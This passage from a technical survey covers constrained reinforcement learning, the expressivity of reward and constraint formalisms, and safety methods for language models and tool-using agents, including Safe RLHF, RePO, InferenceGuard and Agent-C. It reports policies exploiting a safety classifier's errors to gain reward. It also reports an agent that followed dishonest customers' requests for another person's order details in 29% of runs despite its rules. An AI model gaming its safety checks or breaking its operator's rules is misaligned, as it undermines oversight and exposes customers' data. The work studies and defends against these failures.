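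*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers constraints from expert demonstrations. If experts regularly take a longer route when a shorter one would earn more, the shorter one probably violates a constraint. Low and Kumar argue that demonstrations are often harder to obtain than labels, because a person may recognise a dangerous manoeuvre without being able to perform a safe one. The methods they describe also score each state and action separately. An expert controlling the robot with a budget of 1 would take the shortcut after the dry patch and the detour after the wet one. These methods would then treat both actions at the junction as equally permissible.

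| Method | What people provide | Can the learned cost depend on the past? |
|---|---|---|
| SafeSAC-H | Safe or unsafe labels for runs and segments | Yes |
| TraCeS | Labels showing whether a run has broken the rule yet | Yes |
| RLSF | A budget, and labels for segments that contain an unsafe state | No |
| OSIL | A few bad runs and many mixed ones | No |
| TTCT | A written rule, and training runs paired with rules they break | Yes |
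| Inverse constrained learning | Expert demonstrations | Not in the methods that Low and Kumar describe |

### Errors that the policy can exploit

A policy trained with a classifier that is 98% accurate can still be unsafe on every run. Suppose the classifier misses one rare kind of unsafe run that earns a high reward. An agent that discovers these runs can learn to produce only them, so an error that affected 2% of the training data now affects every run. Optimisation makes this discovery likely because it favours high-reward runs that the classifier labels safe, whether or not they are.

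The theory behind TraCeS doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the estimator is accurate on the runs the current policy produces, and each policy update can change those runs. SafeSAC-H met its target under the true rule, so exploitation can't have been severe in those tests. The training data covered an unconstrained agent's whole learning process, including the fast, unsafe behaviour that optimizing for reward would encourage. A designer with a few hundred human labels would have much less coverage.

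Marking a harmless route as unsafe is less dangerous than marking an unsafe route as harmless, but the error can last longer. The agent avoids the route, so people never see the runs that would correct the classifier's mistake.

The main remedy is to keep collecting labels as the policy changes, but the result depends on which runs get labels. With 1,000 labelled runs per task, TraCeS kept the mean cost below 25 on all 12 tasks when a script labelled the most uncertain runs, but on only 10 when the script labelled randomly chosen ones. However, selecting by uncertainty misses runs that the estimator wrongly classifies as safe with high confidence. Also labelling some randomly chosen runs would give people a chance to catch these.

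RLSF selects by novelty instead, showing the evaluator any run with enough states that have not appeared in earlier feedback. This doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, and Chirra and colleagues found that it worked better than selecting by uncertainty or at random. But it only checks whether individual states are new, so it can miss a new sequence of familiar states. If the evaluator had already seen the wet patch in one run and the shortcut in another, RLSF would not show them a run that combined the two, even though that is the one run that breaks the budget.

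## What each kind of constraint can and cannot express

More labels would not fix this weakness in RLSF, because no cost on single steps can express a budget that only a combination of steps breaks. Every way of writing constraints leaves some requirements it cannot express, sometimes because it adds up separate costs for each step and sometimes because it averages over runs.

### What "more expressive" means

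*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms, or ways of specifying what an agent should do. It separates the environment (its states, actions, transition probabilities and starting states) from the objective, which ranks all the policies in an environment from best to worst, with ties allowed. Formalism X is at least as expressive as formalism Y if, in every environment, X can produce every ranking that Y can. X is strictly more expressive if, in at least one environment, it can also produce a ranking that Y can't.

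A constraint on its own ranks policies at only two levels, feasible and infeasible, so for constraints the definition reduces to Wachi and colleagues' test of whether one formulation can be converted into another. Subramani and colleagues prefer full rankings partly because training often fails to find the best policy, so the objective's ranking of the other policies matters.

This definition asks only whether a suitable objective exists. It may still be hard to write down or to optimise.

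### Two policies that no average cost can separate

The robot with a budget of 1 shows what limits on expected cost leave out. One policy flips a coin at the junction. Another remembers the patch and takes the shortcut only after the dry one. They produce the four possible runs with different probabilities:

| Run | Total cost | Coin flip | Shortcut only after dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet patch, shortcut | 2 | ¼ | 0 |
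| Wet patch, detour | 1 | ¼ | ½ |
| Dry patch, shortcut | 1 | ¼ | ½ |
| Dry patch, detour | 0 | ¼ | 0 |

The coin flip breaks the budget in a quarter of its runs, and the other policy never does. But under both policies the robot crosses each patch half the time and takes each route half the time, so their occupancy measures are the same. Whatever costs the designer assigns to the two patches and the two routes, the expected total is

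½c(wet) + ½c(dry) + ½c(shortcut) + ½c(detour)

for both policies. Any limit on this total admits both or excludes both, and so does any combination of such limits. Even a complicated nonlinear function of the occupancy measure gives the two policies the same value.

The designer can distinguish the two policies by using a cost that isn't additive, such as the squared total cost, whose mean is 1.5 for the coin flip and 1 for the policy with memory. Adding the remaining budget to the state also works, because the expected number of shortcuts taken with no budget left is then ¼ for the coin flip and 0 for the policy with memory.

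### Why "always left or always right" is hard to express

If two policies both satisfy a limit on expected cost, an agent that picks one of them at random at the start of each run also satisfies it, because its expected cost is a weighted average of theirs. The occupancy measures that satisfy any set of expected-cost limits therefore form a *convex* set, one that contains every weighted average of its members.

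This rules out some simple requirements. Suppose a robot keeps returning to a fork between two corridors. People can work safely around it if it always goes left or always goes right, so the designer wants to allow both of these policies but exclude unpredictable ones. Any expected-cost limits that allow both policies also allow the policy of flipping a coin at every visit, because its occupancy measure is the average of theirs.

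A single reward function is even more restricted. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from a set of acceptable deterministic policies and look for a reward that makes all of them optimal and all others worse. In one of their examples, an agent has two states and two actions, and must use each action in exactly one state. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. If V₁₂ is the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, then

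V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

because both sides contain the same four rewards. If the two acceptable policies both have the highest possible value, the two unacceptable ones must have it as well. For the same reason, no Markov reward expresses "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

Such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists, but it requires a model of the environment. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

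Several expected-cost limits together can express requirements that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the two-action example with two limits. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted number of actions in a run is 10. If each action is limited to 8 discounted uses, the policies that always use the same action fail. The two acceptable policies use each action about 5 times and pass.

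Miura proves that expected-cost limits can admit every policy on a finite list of good ones and exclude every policy on a finite list of bad ones if and only if no bad policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the good policies' occupancy measures. One limit per bad policy is always enough. Deterministic policies always meet this condition, as long as no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one, because their occupancy measures are corners of the set of possible occupancy measures. Limits can therefore exclude any chosen deterministic policies, but they cannot exclude a random mixture of the good ones. In the example with two actions, an agent that flips a coin at every step uses each action 5 times on average, so it satisfies both limits.

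Expected-cost limits can also *require* randomness, which a single reward can't do. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that the optimal policies for a Markov reward are exactly those that choose, in each state, only among a fixed set of best actions, so always choosing the same one of them is also optimal. In rock-paper-scissors, a designer can limit each move to at most a third of the time, and because the three shares must add up to one, each must then be exactly a third.

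### Scores for whole runs

A designer can avoid the restriction to additive costs by giving each complete run τ a score f(τ) and ranking policies by their average score, E[f(τ)]. Subramani and colleagues show that this method is strictly more expressive than Markov rewards. For example, the score can be −10 for a run that exceeds its budget, or it can be 1 for a run that satisfies a temporal-logic formula and 0 otherwise.

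Scores can also express rules that no finite automaton can check. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) gives the example of n steps of type a followed by exactly n steps of type b, where n can be any number. An automaton with a fixed number of states can't keep track of an unlimited count. According to the paper, such scores usually can't be divided into rewards for single steps, which makes them hard to learn from.

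Subramani and colleagues prove that applying an arbitrary function to the discounted return of each run is as expressive as scoring the run directly. Suppose there are two kinds of step, with rewards of 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.1. The return is then a decimal number whose digits list every step in order, so a function of the return can depend on any detail of the run. But no computer can store infinitely many digits, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that results of this kind may have little practical significance.

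However, averaging still limits what scores can express. Suppose an agent chooses between runs A and B, and the designer wants A with probability at least one half but doesn't care how far the probability exceeds that. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its average score is

p · f(A) + (1 − p) · f(B)

The designer is indifferent between p = 1 and p = ½, so both must give the same average score, which requires f(A) = f(B). But then every policy has the same average score, including the one that always chooses B, so no score for runs can express this requirement. A chance constraint can, because it applies its threshold *after* averaging over runs.

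The same problem affects every-run constraints. An average score that penalises violations ranks a policy with a 1% violation rate above one with a 50% rate, all else equal, but under an every-run constraint both are infeasible. If each run scores 1 for obeying the rule and 0 for breaking it, the best policies are exactly those that always obey, if any exist. But if the designer adds the task's reward to this score, the rule becomes a fixed penalty again.

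Some rankings of policies can't be expressed by assigning each policy a number. Suppose the designer ranks policies by safety and uses reward only to break ties, and both can vary continuously. Each safety level needs its own interval to separate its policies by reward, and these intervals can't overlap. There are uncountably many safety levels, but only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the number line, because each contains a different rational number and the rational numbers are countable.

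### Temporal logic and reward machines

Temporal logic and reward machines can both express rules about the order of events, but Subramani and colleagues prove that each can produce rankings of policies that the other can't.

Temporal logic has the advantage of distinguishing "never" from "almost never". Suppose an agent is in a safe state, and at each step its policy leaves that state permanently with probability α. The probability of staying forever is 1 if α = 0 and 0 if α is positive, however small. Ranking policies by their probability of satisfying the formula "never leave" therefore puts the policy with α = 0 first and all the others in a tie.

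A reward machine can't do this because its rewards are discounted, so a tiny change in the policy makes only a tiny change in the expected total reward. With a reward of 1 for each step in the safe state and a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that never leaves that state has a total of 100. A policy that leaves with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step has an expected total of about 99, even though the agent is certain to leave eventually.

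Reward machines are better than a single formula at expressing degrees of preference. If the environment and policies are deterministic, each policy produces one run, and a formula is either true or false of that run. The formula can therefore divide the policies into at most two groups, whereas a reward machine can rank policy A above B above C by giving them rewards of 1, 0 and −1. For example, a single formula can mark a run as over budget but can't also rank the violations by size.

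### Why occupancy measures look stronger than they are

Subramani and colleagues place functions of occupancy measures near the top of their hierarchy, above both reward machines and scores for whole runs. This seems to contradict the robot example, where such functions cannot detect a difference that a simple reward machine can detect by penalizing a shortcut after the wet patch.

This is because they compare only *stationary* policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. They chose these policies because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce them. For a stationary policy, the occupancy measure determines the probability of each action in every state the agent visits. Together with the transition probabilities, these give the probability of every run. Two stationary policies with the same occupancy measure therefore produce the same distribution of runs.

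Every stationary policy for the robot takes the shortcut with some fixed probability x. Each x gives a different occupancy measure, and the share of runs over budget is x/2, so among stationary policies the occupancy measure determines that share. The policy that remembers the patch is excluded from this comparison because it isn't stationary.

Occupancy measures lose this advantage when policies can depend on history. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that a reward machine can give different totals to two history-dependent policies with the same occupancy measure. Their negative results still hold for history-dependent policies, because a formalism that can't rank the stationary policies correctly can't rank a larger set that includes them. Several of their positive results remain open for this larger set. The larger set matters for trajectory constraints because staying within a budget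 without leaving much of it unused often requires memory.

### Are the inexpressible goals reasonable?

If no reward can express a goal, the problem may be the goal itself. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* (2004) is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. In Subramani and colleagues' summary of the later debate, *Reward is enough* (Silver and colleagues, 2021) argues that maximising one reward is enough to drive most behaviour in natural and artificial intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew and colleagues, 2022) replies that agents need several rewards, and that a single one is inadequate for developing and aligning artificial general intelligence.

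The case for a single number rests on the expected-utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which here are probability distributions over runs, and it requires that these preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
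- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A with a small enough chance of C is still better than B, and C with a small enough chance of A is still worse than B.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery.

When only finitely many runs are possible, preferences over lotteries (probability distributions over runs) satisfy these axioms exactly when each run can be given a score so that ranking lotteries by their average score reproduces the preferences. Any ranking that no choice of scores can reproduce therefore violates at least one axiom.

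Requiring "A with probability at least one half" breaks independence. If A is better than B, then A for certain should be better than a fifty-fifty mixture of A and B, but the designer is indifferent between them. An every-run budget breaks continuity if the designer holds to it no matter how much reward that gives up. Suppose one run earns a large reward within budget, a second earns nothing within budget, and a third exceeds the budget. Under continuity, the designer should prefer the first run with some small chance of the third, perhaps one in a billion, to the second run for certain. But a designer who insists on the budget in every run rejects that gamble however small the chance.

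Subramani and colleagues wonder whether anything more expressive than scores for runs is worth having if policies should be judged by the runs they produce and preferences should satisfy continuity and independence. People accept small risks for ordinary benefits when they drive to work, so few designers would probably give up any amount of reward to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation.

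But this defends scores for whole runs, not ordinary rewards for single steps. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate a theorem from Bowling and colleagues' *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), which shows that Markov rewards require a fifth axiom. Roughly, putting the same step in front of two possible futures may change how much the difference between them matters, but not which is better. (The theorem also allows the discount factor to vary from step to step.)

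Preferences that account for the robot's budget can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose each run's score is its reward, minus 10 if it goes over budget. After the dry patch, the shortcut scores 1 and the detour 0, so the shortcut is better. After the wet patch, the shortcut goes over budget and scores −9, so the detour is better. These preferences seem sensible and satisfy the first four axioms. Adding the remaining budget to the state removes the conflict.

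Completeness can also be questioned. Abel and Ho mention the economist Robert Aumann, who rejected one of the expected-utility axioms, and Ruth Chang, who disputes that every pair of experiences can be compared. Similarly, the engineer may be able to set a collision rate but not say how many trips a collision is worth. A Lagrange multiplier could supply that exchange rate for a single reward, but the rate depends on the environment as well as on the engineer's values, and even the right rate can leave good and bad policies tied.

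The theorems about expressiveness support the case for stating limits separately from the reward, because budgets and rules about order are reasonable goals that a single reward on the original states can't express. The theorems don't refute Silver and colleagues' broader claim, since a reward could produce highly capable behaviour without expressing every possible ranking.

### Expressiveness and tractability

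Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their hierarchy is tractable in general, but they don't study how hard each one is to optimise. Abel and Ho list constrained objectives as more expressive than a single Markov reward and still compatible with *dynamic programming*, which finds the best plan by working backwards from later states. The compatibility holds for each policy step of the Lagrangian method but not for the full constrained problem, whose best policy can violate Bellman's principle.

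The table assumes a finite environment with known transition probabilities. The running times in the last column are for finding the best policy.

| Formalism | Can express | Cannot express | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Markov reward with a fixed penalty | "Prefer fewer collisions" | Equal use of rock, paper and scissors as the only optimum | Polynomial time |
| State constraint on every run | "Never enter this zone" | A budget for the whole run | Polynomial in the number of states |
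| Limits on expected additive costs | "Use each move a third of the time" | "Always left or always right"; the robot's budget on every run | Polynomial time, by linear programme |
| Every-run budget | "No run costs more than 1" | A limit on the average over runs | NP-hard in general; fast if few totals are possible |
| Chance constraint | "At least half of runs succeed" | A limit on how bad the failures are | Polynomial for entering an unsafe set; hard even to approximate for a total cost |
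| Temporal-logic formula | "Never do B after A" | Three or more levels of quality when nothing is random | Polynomial in the size of the product, which can be enormous |
| Reward machine | Different rewards for different orders of events | A jump in value between "never" and "almost never" | Polynomial in the size of the product |
| Any score for whole runs | "n steps of a, then n steps of b" | "A with probability at least one half" | No efficient method in general; may need the whole history |
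| Any function of the occupancy measure | Any threshold on average totals | The difference between the coin flip and the policy that remembers the patch | Efficient for convex problems, but not in general |

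## Constraints on the responses and action sequences of language models

The robot at the junction needs extra memory to make good use of its budget, but a language model already has its history as input, because it generates each word of an answer from the user's prompt and everything it has written so far.

### Text as a state

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the next token, and a trajectory is the complete response. Transitions are deterministic, because the new state is the old text plus the new token. A model working as an agent can also call tools, for example to look up a customer's order. An action is then a tool call, and a trajectory is the full sequence of calls and results.

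Each state contains all the tokens so far, so two responses to the same prompt share states only until they first differ. A condition on a whole response is therefore a condition on its final state, and a designer can turn it into an additive cost by assigning the whole cost at the last token. This requires no extra memory, but there are far too many states for a linear programme. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

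Penalizing a response only at its last token also leaves the credit-assignment problem of finding which part caused the harm. A filter that waits for that penalty can only discard the whole response.

### Safe RLHF

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

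Annotators who give a single overall preference between responses have to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness together, and the two can conflict. A more complete answer to a request for help with a crime is both more helpful and more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge the two separately. The annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

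The judgements of harm train a *cost model*, which reads a prompt x and a complete response y and returns a number C(x, y). The number is positive if the response seems harmful and negative if it seems harmless. Dai and colleagues first write the rule as an every-run constraint:

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response

They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replace it with a limit on the average:

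E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where d is a margin that the designer sets. A Lagrange multiplier, which follows a moving average of the cost, enforces the limit.

The experiments used Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and repeated the process three times. Human annotators judged 53% of the original model's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round. The model also became more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round added new human judgements and, from the second round on, researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged the results. The extreme weights reduced either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the moderate ones also did worse than the multiplier.

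Much of the later work still limits the average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF mainly for the resources needed to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other successors, including SafeDPO, which replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its response.

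### Safe answers that pay for unsafe ones

A limit on the mean cost of a language model's answers can allow harmful answers, because safe ones offset them. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem *safety compensation* and gives the example of a model whose answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, although the second answer is harmful.

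With the non-negative costs used so far, a limit of zero on the mean cost would have ruled out every violation. Negative costs remove that guarantee, because a model can offset the cost of harmful answers by making its harmless ones more cautious than necessary.

The remedy is to count only the positive part of each cost. The training objective, apart from the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, becomes

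E[R(x, y) − λ · max(C(x, y), 0)]

where R is the reward model's score. A very safe answer now contributes zero, the same as a barely safe one, so it can't offset anything, and a limit of zero on the mean again rules out every violation.

In rectified policy optimisation (RePO), λ never falls, because each update raises it in proportion to the mean of max(C, 0), where C is a response's cost. This λ is not a Lagrange multiplier, and the duality-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not apply, because it requires a policy that stays strictly within the limit and no policy can bring that mean below zero. The algorithm sorts each batch of responses by the sign of their cost. It improves only helpfulness on safe responses, but on unsafe ones it also reduces the cost, giving cost four times as much weight as helpfulness when λ is 4. In practice λ has an upper limit, and once it reaches that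 limit it acts as a fixed penalty.

Peng and colleagues began with a model whose mean cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. More training with a limit on the mean did not reduce the number of unsafe responses, whereas training with the rectified cost did. They also compared complete training runs from two starting models:

| Starting model | Training | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
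|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The fifth row shows safety compensation. Llama3.2-3B met the limit on mean cost by a wide margin, yet the same cost model rated almost a quarter of its responses unsafe. RePO did better on both starting models without making them less helpful, but 4–9% of its responses still violated the constraint it was meant to enforce on every response.

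### Confidence in the average

Safe RLHF estimates the mean cost from a sample of responses, so a model that seems to meet the limit may not. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this uncertainty by dividing the prompts into two sets. On the first, they train the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit τ:

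mean cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ

The algorithm then uses the second set, which is not used in training, to calculate an upper confidence bound on the mean cost. If the bound is above τ, it returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The probability that it returns a model whose true mean cost is above τ is at most δ.

This δ is easy to mistake for the share of harmful responses in a chance constraint. Suppose 4,000 test responses have a mean cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound is

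−0.5 + 1.28 × 10 ÷ √4,000 ≈ −0.3

so the model passes with a limit of zero. But if the costs follow a normal distribution, about 48% of the responses have a positive cost. The test gives 90% confidence in the average and says nothing about how often single responses are harmful.

In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times with δ = 0.1, and none of the resulting models exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, that would happen only about 4% of the time, so the rate is probably lower. However, every trained model passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test can reject an unsafe model. In a second experiment, they trained Llama3.2-3B once for each of five limits between 0 and −12. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

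The guarantee also depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the mix may differ, for instance when people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

### A budget for every response

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method intended to keep every response within a budget without retraining the model. Like Sauté RL, it adds the remaining budget to the state. The text already determines the remaining budget, but only through the cost model, so tracking it explicitly helps.

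InferenceGuard works while the model writes:

1. It samples many possible continuations of the text, each 32 tokens long.
2. It gives a large penalty to any continuation that has used up the budget.
3. A small neural network, the critic, reads the language model's internal state and predicts whether the finished response will stay within budget. Continuations that seem likely to fail get the same penalty.
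4. It ranks the others by predicted helpfulness, keeps the best quarter and continues from those.

If no continuation is acceptable, the method tries again and avoids the tokens that failed. Planning in blocks matters for the same reason it does for a braking car. Ji and colleagues also tracked the budget in methods that choose one token at a time, but this didn't help. The remaining budget had no influence until it ran out, and by then these methods could no longer recover.

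Sauté RL's guarantee carries over, so the optimal policy stays within budget with probability one if any policy can. The actual search is approximate, however, and continues with what it has if its last attempt finds nothing acceptable.

The tests used prompts from a standard safety dataset and a cost budget of 10. Beaver-v3 is the model from the third round of Safe RLHF. "Best of 200" means generating 200 complete responses and choosing one, either by applying a fixed weight of 5 to the cost or by excluding responses that exceed the budget.

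| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Within budget | Average reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 1.33 | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best of 200, fixed weight | −0.72 | 54.2% | 5.25 | 58 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best of 200, budget | 0.67 | 60.1% | 7.51 | 58 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard | −1.01 | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver-v3 | None | −2.89 | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
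| Beaver-v3 | Best of 200, fixed weight | −3.62 | 85.8% | 6.61 | 58 |
| Beaver-v3 | Best of 200, budget | −2.98 | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beaver-v3 | InferenceGuard | −2.94 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

The two versions of "best of 200" differ only in how they choose a response. On both models, the fixed weight gave the lower average cost, but the budget kept more responses within the limit. The fixed weight still favored lower costs among answers that were already safe, which also explains its lower reward.

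With Alpaca-7B, 9% of InferenceGuard's responses exceeded the budget, so the program does not meet the budget almost surely, as the theorem describes. A designer could close this gap by returning a fixed refusal whenever the search fails, as long as the refusal is within budget. The search took about 65 times as long as ordinary generation with Alpaca-7B and about 30 times as long with Beaver-v3.

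### When the cost model is wrong

All of these limits apply to the cost model's prediction of harm. Chittepu and colleagues can be confident only that the mean predicted cost is low, and the theorem behind InferenceGuard covers only the predicted total. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to choose responses and to evaluate them, so the 100% for Beaver-v3 shows that the search met the limit on predicted cost. It does not measure how many of those responses a person would call harmless.

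Cost models make many mistakes. The one that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe. Choosing among hundreds of candidate responses can exploit such errors, just as training a policy against a learned classifier can.

A response can also have a low predicted cost because it is badly written. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, one competing method used only the cost model to guide its choice of each token. It kept 82% of Alpaca-7B's responses within budget, but its average reward was 0.19, and the sample answers are barely grammatical.

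The cost model that guided RePO's training rated 96% of the trained Alpaca-7B's responses safe, while GPT-4 rated 72% safe. GPT-4 judged responses to a mostly different set of prompts, and it also rated the untrained model lower than the cost model did, so errors in the cost model may explain only part of the gap. RePO scored higher than Safe RLHF with both judges, which suggests its advantage is real even if the percentages aren't exact.

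People judged the responses directly in the original Safe RLHF experiment, so the fall from 53% to 2.5% doesn't depend on the cost model in this way. But the fall was measured on one set of prompts, and it doesn't guarantee a similar result on others.

### Ordering rules for tool calls

A customer-service agent must confirm a customer's identity before it opens that customer's records. Looking up an order is a privacy breach only if it happens before authentication, so checking each call in isolation can't enforce the rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most defences supplied with such agents check one call or prompt at a time.

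*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each call against the whole run so far. A designer writes rules with words such as "before" and "after", much as in temporal logic. The rule for orders lets the agent look up an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer by email, and only if that customer owns the order. The ownership condition compares data from different calls. An automaton like the one for the kitchen rule would need separate states for every customer, so Agent-C keeps the full list of calls instead.

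When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the list and uses a *solver*, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, to check whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C blocks the call and the model has to propose something else. Agent-C can go back to the point where the call went wrong if the model's inner workings are accessible. Otherwise, it has to request a complete new answer.

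The text of a run records everything the agent has done, but it can omit facts about the world that a rule depends on. For example, one rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, and the original method may appear only in the shop's database. Agent-C therefore also queries the database.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, running each task three times with another language model playing the customer. AgentSpec is an earlier system of rules for tool calls. The table shows the retail results, where "completed" means the agent finished the task without breaking a rule.

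| Model | Protection | Runs that kept the rules | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |

The system's soundness theorem predicts the 100%. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, because a stricter filter could easily have made the agents less useful. Part of the rise comes from the scoring, which didn't count a task as completed if the agent broke a rule. But on the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 35.8% with Agent-C and 38.7% with AgentSpec. Checking made ordinary runs with Qwen3-32B 44% slower.

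Agent-C made the most difference when customers were dishonest. In 17 further retail tasks, the customer tried to get something forbidden, such as the details of another person's order. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs, even though its instructions contained the same rules. With Agent-C, it never did.

This guarantee depends on the written rules and on the records that Agent-C reads, whereas the limits on responses depend on a learned cost model. For actions that need the customer's consent, the experimenters added a tool that records that the customer has agreed. The solver can check whether the agent called this tool, but not whether the customer agreed.

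A rule such as "after opening a file, close it" never blocks a call, like the liveness properties of temporal logic. Agent-C checks such rules when the agent tries to finish, and if one is still unmet, the run ends with an error. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, likewise leave these rules until the run is over. Their system also gives each finished run a score:

1 − (total weight of broken rules) ÷ (total weight of all rules)

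The experiments covered seven models and 12 kinds of multi-step task, with two ways of responding to a violation. The milder one blocks the call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. This raised the scores of five of the seven models. The stricter one ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Four of the seven models scored worst under it because they had no chance to recover.

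Elkoussy and Perez then used the rule-following score as half of the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-4B. The other half depended on a correct final answer and on similarity to a reference run. On types of tasks not in the training data, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and the rule-following score by 17.5. The reward still applies a fixed penalty for breaking rules, so an agent that must never break one also needs a check on each call.
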